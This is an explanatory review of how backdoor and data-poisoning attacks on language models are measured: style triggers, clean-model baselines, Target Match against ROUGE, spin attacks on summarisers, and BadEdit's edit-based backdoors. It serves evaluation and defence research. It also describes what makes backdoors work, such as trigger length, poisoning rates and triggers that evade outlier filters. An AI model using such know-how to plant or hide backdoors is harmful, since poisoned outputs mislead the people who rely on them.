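Shen and colleagues argue that a success rate can mislead partly because rewriting can produce text so unlike the training data that the model misclassifies it. To look for such text, they used a language model to measure how improbable each rewritten input was, and flagged 21.1% of the SST-2 inputs in the poetry style as unusual.

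Rewriting can also change the correct label. The style program may turn a negative review into "this is the great work of polanski", for which "positive" is the right answer. Shen and colleagues found such cases with a method for detecting mislabelled data, then read the candidates themselves.

Gupta and colleagues asked people to judge whether rewritten SST-2 texts kept their original labels. The Bible style scored 0.80 out of 1 and the syntactic trigger 0.62. Some of the shortfall probably reflects disagreement among the judges, because Gupta and colleagues' own attack, which changes or adds individual words, scored only 0.78.

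These causes do not seem large enough to explain the style baselines. Even if clean BERT misclassified all the unusual inputs (21%), rewriting changed the correct label of another 20%, and ordinary mistakes added 9%, the total would be 50%, but the baseline for the poetry style was 79%. The test for unusual text may have missed some inputs, but it would have to have missed many to explain the difference.

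Results from *BITE* give a stronger reason for doubt. Gupta and colleagues also used BERT, SST-2 and the Bible style, but they poisoned only 1% of the training data and kept every label correct by adding the trigger only to texts that already belonged to the target class. Their *backdoored* model gave the target label on 17.0% of the triggered test inputs. A clean model would presumably do so no more often, so their baseline is unlikely to have been above 17%, compared with the 80% that Shen and colleagues measured for their clean model. On hate speech, the backdoored model reached 55.3%, also well below Shen and colleagues' clean model.

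One possible explanation is that Shen and colleagues included inputs already in the target class in the style tests. They can't have done so for the syntactic trigger on AG News, where the baseline of 6% is far below the 25% expected by chance. If such inputs made up half of the SST-2 style test and all counted as successes, excluding them would lower the baseline from 80% to 60%, which is still much more than 17%. Differences in the rewriting software's settings or in the target label might explain the remaining gap.

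*Mind the Style of Text!* also tests style rewriting as an evasion attack on unaltered models. The attacker rewrites each input in several styles, with several versions of each, until the model mislabels it or the attempts run out. BERT mislabelled 91.5% of SST-2 inputs, 51.3% of hate speech inputs and 58.4% of AG News inputs, so style rewriting can fool a clean model. One would expect an attacker with many attempts, for whom any wrong label counts, to do better than a single rewrite aimed at one label, but Shen and colleagues' baselines on hate speech and AG News are higher than these figures. The comparison is rough because the evasion tests covered texts from every class, but it is another reason not to treat 80% to 90% as the normal baseline for a style trigger.

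The figures for the syntactic trigger agree better. Gupta and colleagues report an ASR of 30.9% on SST-2, about five points above the 25.5% that Shen and colleagues found without a backdoor. If that baseline also applies to Gupta and colleagues' experiment, most of the 30.9% came from the paraphrasing. The attack that Gupta and colleagues propose may have a similar problem. It inserts words that already tend to appear in training texts with the target label, so a clean model might well respond to them too.

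### Is it right to subtract the baseline?

The comparison is a sound controlled experiment. Both models receive identical inputs and differ only in their training data, so the gap between their success rates measures what the poisoning added, apart from some variation between training runs. The gap excludes ordinary mistakes, misread paraphrases and texts whose correct label has changed.

However, a high baseline makes the gap hard to interpret. If a clean model already gives the target label on 80% of triggered inputs, even a perfect backdoor can't have an ASRD above 20 points. Bible style has an ASRD of 14.7 points on SST-2, far below the 91.1 for an inserted word, but only 20 points were available. With the clean-model baseline in place of the floor, the correction formula gives 74% on SST-2 and 86% on AG News, so the backdoor was fairly effective on inputs that the rewriting alone had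 not already switched to the target label. On hate speech the formula gives 11%, so the backdoor did little by either measure. Shen and colleagues left that dataset out of their defence tests for this reason.

The formula assumes that every input that fools the clean model also fools the backdoored one, which may not be true of two separately trained models. If 80 of 100 triggered reviews fool the clean model and 90 fool the backdoored one, the ASRD is 10 points and the corrected figure is 50%. But if the backdoored model labelled 5 of those 80 correctly, it must have given the target label to 15 of the other 20, or 75%. A tester who has both models' answers can avoid the assumption by counting how many of the triggered inputs that the clean model labels correctly are given the target label by the backdoored model.

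The absolute value in the definition of the ASRD is unhelpful, since a backdoored model that gives the target label less often than a clean one also gets a positive score. The ASRD also does not detect a broken model. If the baseline is 8%, a model that always answers with the target label has an ASRD of 92 points.

Whether to subtract the baseline depends on the question. A spammer doesn't care whether a message reaches the inbox because of a backdoor or because the filter misclassifies biblical prose. For the filter's owner, the raw ASR is a fair measure of exposure to that message. The baseline matters when the question is how much harm the tampering did, or whether removing the backdoor would help. Shen and colleagues recommend using the ASRD for attacks presented as backdoors, and comparing attacks presented as evasion with other evasion methods.

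### A checklist for reading a classification ASR

1. Find out whether the test includes inputs from the target class. If it does, use that class's actual share of the test set as the floor, since $1/k$ is right only for balanced classes.
2. If the paper does not specify, look at its weakest attacks. Scores that bunch around 50% with two classes and 25% with four suggest that the authors counted the target class.
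3. Read the clean accuracy beside the ASR, in case the model is guessing or giving one answer to everything.
4. Look for a clean-model baseline from the same experiment, above all when the trigger rewrites the text. A baseline borrowed from another paper may be wrong by 60 points.
5. Check whether anybody read a sample of the rewritten texts to see if their labels still held.
6. Note how much of the training data the attacker controlled. The syntactic trigger scored 98% on SST-2 when Shen and colleagues kept the original settings, in which a fifth of the training samples carried poison and had changed labels. In Gupta and colleagues' tests with correct labels, it scored 50% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 31% at 1%.
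7. Compare raw ASRs only between tests with the same dataset, target label and counting rule. For prompted models, the prompt and the label words need to match too.

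## How is an attack on summarisation measured, and what have tests found?

An attack on a classifier changes a label, which a summary doesn't have. Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2024) point out in *Turning Generative Models Degenerate* that flipping a label becomes ambiguous for generated text, because an article has many acceptable summaries and none of them has one obvious opposite.

The correct summary of one news story in the data reports a charity's view that people leaving prison in Wales badly need more housing. A false summary could deny the need, move it to Scotland or attribute the view to the government. A tester can't tell which of these counts as a successful attack without knowing what the attacker wanted.

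A summary can be accurate and still serve an attacker, for example by describing events in words that make a charity look hysterical. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, argue that this is possible only in tasks with several correct outputs. A review classifier, by contrast, has one correct label for each review, so any other label is a mistake.

### Three kinds of target output

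Jiang and colleagues divide target outputs into three kinds:

1. **Altered meaning.** The attacker changes what the summary claims, for instance by turning negative statements into positive ones or replacing every number with 0.
2. **Inserted content.** The attacker adds an insult or a misleading sentence and leaves the rest of the summary alone.
3. **Wholesale replacement.** The model ignores the article and writes something unrelated.

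An attack that replaces the whole summary is the easiest to score, because the target output and the correct summary have almost no words in common. If the attack inserts content, a tester can search for the planted text. An attack that changes the summary's meaning is the hardest to score, because one added "not" or one changed date can make the summary false while leaving nearly every other word in place.

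### Five ways to score free text

| Method | How it works | False successes | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword match | A program searches the output for planted words | The output denies the planted claim, or the article itself contains the words | Paraphrases and misspellings |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | A program counts the words that the output shares with the target output | A correct summary that happens to share most of its words with the target | Planted text surrounded by a lot of other text |
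| Sentiment or toxicity classifier | A second model labels the output | Nonsense full of cheerful words, or a fair summary of a cheerful story | Changed facts, irony, mild slant |
| Judge model | A language model reads the output and answers a question about it | Fluent text that the judge misreads | Errors the judge overlooks or that its instructions don't mention |
| Human review | People read the output and decide | Readers who expect an attack and see one everywhere | Small changes in long texts, and rare failures if the sample is small |

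Keyword matching and word overlap give the same result to anyone who scores the same outputs, whereas a classifier's result depends on which classifier the tester uses. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov applied two sentiment classifiers, both trained on Yelp reviews, to text from an unaltered GPT-2, an early text generator. One labelled 48.3% of the text positive and the other 39.6%. A tester who switched classifiers could therefore mistake a difference of nearly nine points for an effect of the attack.

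A judge model can check for things that a keyword search can't, such as whether a summary blames the wrong person, so it suits open-ended attacks. Its verdicts can change with the wording of the question, so a tester should compare a sample of them with human decisions. Human reviewers also disagree with one another, as they probably did about the rewritten film reviews in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

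### Why overlap with the target can fail

ROUGE comes in several versions. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest matching sequence. The formula for ROUGE-1 is

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the output} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

A model's summary is normally scored against a human-written reference, but some testers measure an attack by scoring the summary against the attacker's target output instead, much as Sun and colleagues did with BLEU for translation and dialogue.

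Jiang and colleagues show that a failed attack can still get a high ROUGE score when the output is compared with the attacker's target. Suppose the trigger should make the model write "The following news is fake:" and then the correct summary. For the story about Welsh housing, the correct summary has 17 words and the target output has 22. If the model ignores the trigger and writes only the correct summary, the attack has failed completely, but all 17 words match and ROUGE-1 is 2 × 17 / (17 + 22), or 0.87 out of a maximum of 1.

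With a correct summary of $n$ words and a planted phrase of $p$ words, a failed attack scores

$$\frac{2n}{2n + p}$$

so the problem gets worse as summaries get longer. A five-word phrase and a 50-word summary give 0.95.

These examples assume that the model reproduces the human summary word for word, which real models rarely do. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's unaltered model had a ROUGE-1 of 0.42 on CNN/DailyMail. With that much overlap and a 50-word summary, a failed attack would score about 0.40 against the target and a successful one about 0.47. The failed attack no longer looks successful, but the scores are still too close to distinguish the two easily.

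ROUGE can also give a successful attack a low score. In text completion, the model continues a passage that may stop mid-sentence, so it may finish the sentence before it produces the target output. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the model completes a sentence about a retirement account and then writes the whole target text. ROUGE-1 is only 0.4 because the words that complete the account sentence lower the score.

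The same weakness affects how clean performance is measured. If the backdoor goes off on an ordinary article and adds the "fake" warning, the output still gets a ROUGE score of 0.87 against the correct summary, so an owner who checked only ROUGE would think the model was working well.

### Target Match

Jiang and colleagues propose searching for selected phrases from the target output instead. Let $T$ be the set of target phrases, $D$ a set of test inputs and $M(x)$ the model's output for input $x$. Then

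$$\text{Target Match}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\mathbf{1}\left[t \text{ appears in } M(x)\right]$$

The inner sum gives the share of target phrases in one output, and the outer sum averages this share over all inputs. Testers calculate this average on triggered inputs, as a graded form of the attack success rate (ASR), and again on clean inputs, as a graded false trigger rate. If "The following news is fake" is the only target phrase, the failed attack above scores 0% on the triggered input, and the backdoor that activates by accident scores 100% on the clean one.

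Suppose there are four target phrases and two triggered articles. The first summary contains three of the phrases and the second contains none. Target Match is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{0}{4}\right) = 37.5\%$$

The ASR is 50% if an output needs only one of the four phrases to count as a success, and 0% if it needs all four. Either rule is defensible, but readers have to know which one the test used.

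An average also doesn't show how the phrases are spread across summaries. Two summaries with two phrases and one phrase would also give 37.5%. An earlier paper by the same group, *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2023), allows a check on the spread because it also reports the share of outputs with a ROUGE-1 above 0.8 against the target. In one test on summaries, that share was 50.7% and Target Match was 50.8%, so nearly every summary must have contained either the whole target text or none of it.

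How well Target Match works depends on the phrases chosen. In both studies, the target output was a passage about tumour lysis syndrome, a complication of cancer treatment, and the phrases were medical terms such as "hyperkalemia". These terms almost never appear in news or legislation, so the clean-model baseline was practically zero. A common phrase such as "the government" would have had a much higher baseline. Target Match also needs phrases that stay the same from one article to the next, so it can't measure an attack that makes summaries more flattering in different words each time.

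### Results from small models

Both studies used the same models and datasets. T5-small, with about 60 million parameters, summarised US congressional bills (BillSum) and BBC news stories (XSum). GPT-2 continued Wikipedia articles (WikiText) and emails between Enron employees (AESLC). The usual trigger was a short text about the planet Mars, and poisoned samples made up 1% to 10% of the training data. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

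In 2023, Jiang and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights, with *prefix-tuning*, which leaves them unchanged. Prefix-tuning trains a small set of extra numbers, called virtual tokens, that work like an instruction placed before the input. The table gives Target Match for inputs with the trigger at the start of the text, rounded to whole percentages.

| Dataset | Task | Training samples | Full, 1% poisoned | Full, 5% | Full, 10% | Prefix, 1% | Prefix, 5% | Prefix, 10% |
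|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BillSum | Summarisation | 18,949 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| XSum | Summarisation | 56,670 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| WikiText | Completion | 9,321 | 0% | 4% | 45% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| AESLC | Completion | 5,884 | 0% | 21% | 79% | 2% | 79% | 86% |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that text completion seems harder to attack than summarisation. With full fine-tuning, poisoning 1% of the data was enough to attack both summarisation datasets, while completion needed at least 5%, even though the completion triggers were longer relative to the text.

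However, the datasets differ in size, so 1% is about 570 poisoned samples on XSum but only about 60 on AESLC. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned samples may matter more than the percentage, so the small completion datasets may have made the attack look harder at 1%. The number can't be the whole explanation, because about 190 poisoned samples were enough on BillSum, while about 470 on WikiText (5%) had almost no effect with full fine-tuning.

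With prefix-tuning, however, about 570 poisoned samples had no effect on XSum, while 470 on WikiText produced a Target Match of 98%. The summarisation tests also used T5-small and the completion tests GPT-2, so it is unclear whether differences in the results come from the difficulty of the task or the susceptibility of the model. The evidence supports only the conclusion that, with full fine-tuning, GPT-2 needed more poisoned data for completion than T5-small did for summaries.

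The effect of the trigger's position differs between datasets. With full fine-tuning and 10% poisoned data, moving the trigger from the start to a random position raised Target Match from 45% to 99% on WikiText but lowered it from 100% to 66% on BillSum. This may be because the bills are long. Testers often shorten inputs to fit a model (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov allowed at most 512 tokens for news articles), and a trigger in the discarded part can't work. Target Match for random positions on BillSum was 68% with 5% poisoned data and 66% with 10%, which would be consistent with about a third of the triggers being cut off. If so, the lower score would reflect how the testers prepared the text more than how well the model had learned the backdoor.

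Some of the figures are also less certain than they look. Jiang and colleagues averaged three runs. With prefix-tuning and 5% poisoned data on AESLC, the average was 79%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. On WikiText with the trigger at the start, the standard deviation was zero to four decimal places, so the runs apparently don't measure how much the result would change if someone retrained the model.

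### Does a single rare word work?

Classification attacks often use one rare word, such as "cf", as the trigger. In the 2024 study, Jiang and colleagues tested such a trigger with prefix-tuning and 5% poisoned data. Target Match was close to zero on BillSum and WikiText, and well below the score for the Mars trigger on XSum and AESLC. They concluded that rare-word triggers are ineffective for generation.

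Their earlier result contradicts the general claim. In 2023, they put "cf" in front of BillSum texts, with 10% of the data poisoned. With full fine-tuning, ROUGE-1 against the target output was 1.0, meaning the model reproduced the target's words for every triggered bill. With prefix-tuning it was 0.12, barely above the 0.09 that a clean model scored because any two English texts share some words. A single rare word can therefore control a summariser, and the failure was due at least as much to the tuning method as to the task.

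With "cf" as the trigger, Target Match on BillSum rose above 10% on clean inputs in some set-ups but stayed near zero on triggered inputs. This side effect is puzzling because a model that does not respond to the trigger should produce the target text about equally often with and without it.

Trigger length clearly mattered under prefix-tuning. Jiang and colleagues measure it relative to the input:

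$$\text{word length ratio} = \frac{\text{length of the trigger}}{\text{average length of the input texts}}$$

The Mars trigger for BillSum is 50 words long, about 3.4% of the length of an average bill, so an average bill in the dataset has roughly 1,500 words. The single-word trigger "cf" would be one word in 1,500 in such a bill, compared with one in 20 in a typical SST-2 sentence.

To test the trigger's length separately from its content, the researchers repeated "cf" until it was as long as the Mars text, then tried fewer repetitions. Longer triggers were more successful on all the datasets they reported in detail. With only a quarter of the repetitions, the attack had almost no success on WikiText or AESLC. At equal length, the repeated "cf" did about as well as the Mars text on summaries but worse on completion.

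With the Mars trigger on BillSum, Target Match also rose with the number of virtual tokens, from 20% with 20 tokens to nearly 100% with more than 40. A long trigger may help most when the tuning method can change little about the model, which would explain why one word was enough with full fine-tuning.

The Mars text was also harder to detect. A filter that removed the 10% of training samples with the most unusual wording caught 60–70% of the poisoned BillSum samples containing repeated "cf", but only 9–10% of those containing the Mars text, about what removing 10% of the samples at random would catch.

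### Attacks that change the slant

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made a summariser adopt the attacker's chosen tone, or *spin*, whenever an article mentions a particular name. They counted the attack as successful if a sentiment classifier labelled the summary positive. A keyword search would not work because the summary should still fit the article, so there is no fixed target output to search for.

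Their main model was BART-base, with 140 million parameters. In the table, the spun model has a backdoor for positive summaries.

| Dataset | Positive, clean model | Positive, spun model without trigger | Positive, spun model with trigger | ROUGE-1, clean model | ROUGE-1, spun model with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (BBC news) | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% | 0.417 | 0.402 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 0.422 | 0.408 |
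| SAMSum (chat messages) | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% | 0.480 | 0.465 |
| BigPatent (patents) | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% | 0.401 | 0.399 |
| Newsroom (news) | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% | 0.386 | 0.350 |

A clean model already writes many positive summaries, so the raw percentages exaggerate the attack's effect. Applying the same correction as for classification, and assuming the trigger never makes a positive summary negative, the attack changed about 41% of the XSum summaries that would not otherwise have been positive, 20% on CNN/DailyMail and 5% on Newsroom. On BigPatent, most summaries were already positive, so a gain of only 8 points works out at 49%, the same as on SAMSum.

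On BigPatent, the attack also had a side effect that ROUGE scores barely reflected. For texts without the trigger, the share of positive summaries fell from 83.6% to 44.3%, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 0.401 to 0.394. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had trained the model against positive summaries of texts without the trigger so that the spin would not affect ordinary articles. Because most summaries in this dataset are positive, that training seems to have made ordinary summaries more negative.

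A larger concern is that the same classifier was used to train the spun model and to score it. The training rewarded summaries that the classifier labelled positive, so the model could learn the classifier's mistakes along with real positivity. One experiment removed the parts of the training objective that kept triggered summaries accurate and ordinary summaries unspun. The classifier then labelled about 100% of triggered summaries positive, although their ROUGE-1 was close to zero and they were useless as summaries.

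Spun summaries with the same label and normal ROUGE scores can still differ in how likely they are to mislead a reader. One that might mislead describes "a strong sense of optimism" in a former mining area. Another, which begins "A badass lion has escaped", is merely odd, though its ROUGE-1 is slightly higher than that of the clean model's summary. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left it to future studies to test whether people would believe such summaries or be persuaded by them.

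They give two main reasons why the spin often failed. Its effect depends on where the name appears in the article, and some news is too grim for a summary that is both coherent and positive. Results also varied with the name used as the trigger. Across 15 names, the share of positive summaries ranged from 49.6% for "David Attenborough" to 70.7% for "Mozilla". They report the same baseline of 41.2% for every name, so they apparently did not measure it separately for each one. A name can affect the sentiment of a summary even in an unaltered model, which could account for a little of the difference.

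Fine-tuning the spun model again on clean XSum articles, as a buyer might, weakened the spin. Only 44.8% of triggered summaries were then positive, 3.6 points above the clean model. Using the spun model to write poisoned training samples for a new model worked better, and 53.7% of the new model's triggered summaries were positive.

### Poisoning without a trigger

Some attacks change a summariser's behaviour on every input. They have no trigger, so they are not strictly backdoors, and a tester has to compare the poisoned model with a clean one on the same ordinary articles. They are still useful for studying measurement because ROUGE often cannot detect their effects.

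In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) fine-tuned BART, T5 and Pegasus on 2,000 samples each from a news dataset and a dataset of scientific papers. They replaced between 2.5% and 50% of the summaries with versions that reversed the sentiment or added toxic remarks, choosing the samples with the greatest estimated influence on the model. When the replacements reversed the sentiment, poisoning 5% of the data changed the output slightly, and poisoning 30% changed it greatly in all three models.

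The *sentiment inversion rate* pairs each sentence of a summary with a matching sentence in the article and checks whether a classifier gives the two opposite labels. It suits a change from "bad number" to "good number" in a report on jobs, but works less well for false statements of fact whose sentiment is hard to classify. For example, after training on 10% reversed summaries, one model began a report on a robbery with "Thieves have not stolen more than 2 million worth of books", and went on to deny nearly everything else in the story.

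The rate also varied widely between datasets. Thota and Nilizadeh selected influential samples using one model and trained a different model on the poisoned data. When 10% of the summaries in that data were reversed, the second model inverted between 18% and 59% of its news summaries, but only 6% to 13% of its scientific ones. Scientific abstracts are usually neutral in tone, so they may have less sentiment to invert.

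Google's Perspective API, a classifier, scored the toxicity of the summaries from 0 to 1. When 15% or more of the data was poisoned, the average score was between 0.5 and 0.7, about as high as the 0.68 for the toxic summaries used in training.

Thota and Nilizadeh also found that poisoning had an unintended effect. BART, T5 and Pegasus normally write *abstractive* summaries, which reword the content, but after poisoning they became more *extractive*, copying sentences from the article. To measure this, the researchers matched each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the article and averaged the similarity scores. The shift began at 7.5% poisoned data for BART and 10% for T5 and Pegasus. A high score does not show that the copying was exact or that the summary was accurate, because a close paraphrase, or a copied sentence with "not" added, can also score highly.

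Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, tested the same kind of poisoning on nine models, including LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3, and six datasets, including CNN/DailyMail. This extends the evidence to much larger and newer models than T5-small, although without triggers it cannot confirm or refute the earlier findings about trigger length and position. They used a different scorer for each of four attack goals:

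| Attack goal | How they scored it | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sentiment | A classifier labels the article and the summary, and flags a pair only if one is positive and the other negative | It can't flag a neutral article with a negative summary |
| Toxic content | LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, flags unsafe summaries | It may flag a fair summary of a violent event |
| False facts | AlignScore, a trained model, rates from 0 to 1 how well the article supports the summary | One wrong date in a long summary may hardly lower the rating |
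| Social bias | A program counts harmful descriptions near each social group and takes the largest gap between groups | It misses stereotypes that contain no harmful words, such as making every manager a man |

Thota and Nilizadeh used these scorers to find poisoned training samples, and used most of the same tools to check the model after reversing the samples' effect. By that measure, the repair removed the unwanted behaviour in about 85% of cases. But if a scorer fails to detect a kind of error, both the search and the final check will miss it.

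The copying appeared again in all nine models. With 10% poisoned data, the similarity score rose from 0.59–0.71 to 0.77–0.90, and the repair brought it back to 0.62–0.74. Thota and Nilizadeh therefore argue that a high ROUGE score is not enough to show that a repair has worked. Copied sentences can share many words with a human summary, so a model that copies instead of summarising in its own words may still score well. A false fact can be even harder to detect with ROUGE. Changing one word in an otherwise perfect 50-word summary lowers ROUGE-1 only from 1 to 0.98, even if that word is the name of the person accused of a crime.

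## What do tests on factual statements and opinions show?

CounterFact, the dataset of factual statements, avoids most of the problems of scoring summaries because each answer is a single name or word. To score a model's completion of "The mother tongue of Barack Obama is", a program only needs to check for "English". Such short answers also make the test close to classification.

### Subject, relation and object

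In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built CounterFact to test whether they could change one fact that a language model had learned. They divide a fact into three parts. In "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the Space Needle is the *subject*, being in a city is the *relation* and Seattle is the *object*. The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object.

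Each of the 21,919 records contains a false object to replace the true one. *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) shows a record about Go Hyeon-jeong, in which the edit changes her mother tongue from Korean to French. The false object always comes from the same relation, so one language replaces another. A relation has about 60 different objects on average.

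Meng and colleagues were studying model editing, where an edit should change some answers and leave the rest alone. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) call the inputs that an edit should affect its *scope*. For example, if an edit makes a model name Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister, it should also change the model's answer to "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" but not its answer to a question about a mountain.

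CounterFact has prompts for checking both sides of that boundary. Meng and colleagues calculate three scores after each edit:

- *Efficacy* is the share of edited facts for which the model now finds the false object more probable than the true one.
- The *paraphrase score* makes the same comparison on reworded prompts.
- The *neighbourhood score* uses other subjects that share the true object, and gives the share for which the model still prefers the truth. After an edit that turns one French speaker into an English speaker, a prompt such as "The native language of Montesquieu is", which *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) gives as an example, should still produce "French".

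In symbols, with $s$ for the subject, $r$ for the relation, $o^{*}$ for the false object and $o^{c}$ for the correct one,

$$\text{Efficacy} = \text{share of edits for which } P(o^{*} \mid s, r) > P(o^{c} \mid s, r)$$

These are some of Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-J, a text generator with 6 billion parameters. ROME is their own editing method.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score |
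|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the false fact | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Plain fine-tuning scores best here on efficacy, but it also made the model prefer the false object for nearly nine in ten neighbouring subjects. Efficacy alone can therefore mislead, as can an attack success rate (ASR) reported without a false trigger rate.

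Efficacy also needs a baseline, since the unedited model already preferred the false object in 16.3% of cases. The measure is also lenient because it compares only two answers. If an edited model gives the false answer "French" a probability of 2%, the true answer "Korean" 1% and "English" 40%, the edit counts as a success even though the model would answer "English". Researchers still use this definition, for example in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), which also tests GPT-J.

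### Why use a fact-editing test for backdoors?

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) plants backdoors by model editing, and takes the CounterFact dataset and its theory of how models store facts from that field. According to this theory, some layers of a language model work like a lookup table. A *key* represents the subject, and the layer returns a *value* that carries what the model has learned about it. Model editing changes the value that goes with a key. A backdoor similarly links a trigger to a target output, so *BadEdit* treats the trigger as the key and the target output as the value.

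Editing was also expected to need little data and time and to do little damage. The attack needed 15 samples per task and changed layers containing 2% to 3% of the model's weights. On GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it took two minutes, while the fine-tuning attacks took 1.25 to 2.25 hours on a full training set.

An edit to a fact should affect one subject and leave related subjects unchanged, but a backdoor should affect every subject when the trigger is present and none when it is absent. A neighbourhood score therefore can't show whether a backdoor works, so a tester has to compare the same prompts with and without the trigger. Li and colleagues point out that the model's internal representation of a trigger varies with the surrounding text, so one example is not enough to teach the model the link.

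Li and colleagues kept the word "efficacy" in *BadEdit* but reversed its meaning. For Meng and colleagues, high efficacy means that the model favours the false answer. In *BadEdit*, efficacy is the share of prompts *without* the trigger for which the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the attacker's.

### One attack on four tasks

Li and colleagues attacked GPT2-XL and GPT-J on two classification datasets, SST-2 and AG News, and two generation datasets, CounterFact and ConvSent. ConvSent prompts ask for an opinion on a topic. The usual trigger was the meaningless string "tq", inserted at a random place in the prompt.

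The researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR) with zero-shot prompts, and again after further training on clean data. For SST-2 and AG News, they fine-tuned the model on the task's whole training set. For CounterFact and ConvSent, they instruction-tuned it on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses.

| Dataset | Target output | GPT2-XL, zero-shot | GPT2-XL, after clean training | GPT-J, zero-shot | GPT-J, after clean training |
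|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | "Negative" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.3% |
| AG News | "Sports" | 99.95% | 99.9% | 100% | 85.1% |
| CounterFact | "Hungarian" | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| ConvSent | A negative opinion | 96.4% | 82.5% | 96.9% | 84.4% |

The clean-model baseline was below 0.1% on the first three datasets in the zero-shot tests, and 5% to 7% on ConvSent. Few-shot prompts made almost no difference to the attack on SST-2 and AG News.

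The chance floor does not inflate the SST-2 figures. With a few-shot prompt, the clean GPT2-XL labelled 86.1% of ordinary sentences correctly but gave the target label to only 0.5% of triggered ones. That would be impossible if the triggered set included the usual share of negative sentences, so Li and colleagues must have left those out.

Clean performance barely changed either. GPT2-XL's zero-shot accuracy on SST-2 was 57.8% before and after the attack, and on AG News it went from 51.9% to 52.2%. But 57.8% is not far above the 50% or so expected from guessing, so the attack had little room to lower it. The few-shot result is better evidence, because accuracy started much higher, at 86.1%, and did not change.

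Nearly every zero-shot score is close to 100%, so the table can't show which of the first three tasks is hardest to attack. Only ConvSent's scores are noticeably lower, especially after instruction tuning. Its 14-point drop on GPT2-XL might mean that backdoors in free text are more fragile. However, GPT-J lost 15 points on AG News after training on clean news items. That training and instruction tuning are too different for a direct comparison, but CounterFact went through the same instruction tuning as ConvSent and lost nothing.

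### Is "Hungarian" a label?

CounterFact covers many kinds of relations, including where buildings stand and what jobs people do. Li and colleagues used only one, "The mother tongue of", which has more records than most. They also used only one target, "Hungarian", and an attack succeeds if that is the model's most probable next word after a prompt containing the trigger.

This is very close to a classification test. The prompts all ask the same question, the plausible answers form a short list of languages, and the target never changes. The main difference from AG News is that there are many languages instead of four topics, and the model is not given the list. One advantage over the usual classification datasets is that "Hungarian" is rarely the right answer, so a clean model almost never gives it and the raw ASR needs no correction.

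The score does not depend on anything the model writes after the planted word. In one example, the triggered model calls the French politician Michel Rocard a native speaker of Hungarian, then adds that he comes from the Slovak Republic and used to be Hungary's prime minister. Li and colleagues note that the planted word can lead the model into further false statements. These are probably worse for a reader than the wrong language.

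A test with many relations would be harder because the target output would have to change with the prompt. The attacker would need a false city for a building and a false employer for a person. *BadEdit* has no such test. In *MEGen*, Qiu and colleagues also used CounterFact, but their target was planted text instead of a false fact.

The measures of clean performance on CounterFact also differ in how much they can detect. The clean GPT2-XL had an efficacy of 98.9%, meaning that it preferred the true language to "Hungarian" on that share of ordinary prompts, but its accuracy was only 42.4%. A model could get half of its previously correct answers wrong and keep an efficacy near 100%, as long as it didn't start to favour "Hungarian". Efficacy is therefore a good way to detect whether a model has started to favour the backdoor's target on ordinary prompts, but it can easily miss general damage.

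### Opinions on a topic

Mitchell and colleagues made ConvSent to test whether an edit could change a chatbot's attitude to one topic without affecting its attitude to others. They collected 15,989 topics, including ghost hunting and singing in the shower, with prompts such as "What do you think of bananas?" They could not score replies by exact match because no single reply is correct.

Their solution was to avoid scoring new replies. They prepared positive and negative replies in advance and measured how probable the edited model found them. Let $\ell^{+}$ be the average log-probability per token of replies with the desired sentiment, $\ell^{-}$ the same for replies with the opposite sentiment, and $\ell^{+}_{\text{before}}$ the value of $\ell^{+}$ before the edit. Then

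$$\text{edit success} = \sigma(\ell^{+} - \ell^{-}) \times \min\left(1,\; e^{\,\ell^{+} - \ell^{+}_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The left factor rises as the model comes to prefer the desired sentiment. The right factor falls if the model now finds those replies less likely than it used to, which may mean that it has wandered off the topic.

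If $\ell^{+}$ is −2, $\ell^{-}$ is −3 and $\ell^{+}_{\text{before}}$ was −1.5, the left factor is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, the right factor is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, and edit success is their product, 0.44. A model with no preference gets 0.5 on the left factor, so this measure has a chance level too. Three of the editing methods that Mitchell and colleagues tested scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which they treat as no better than random.

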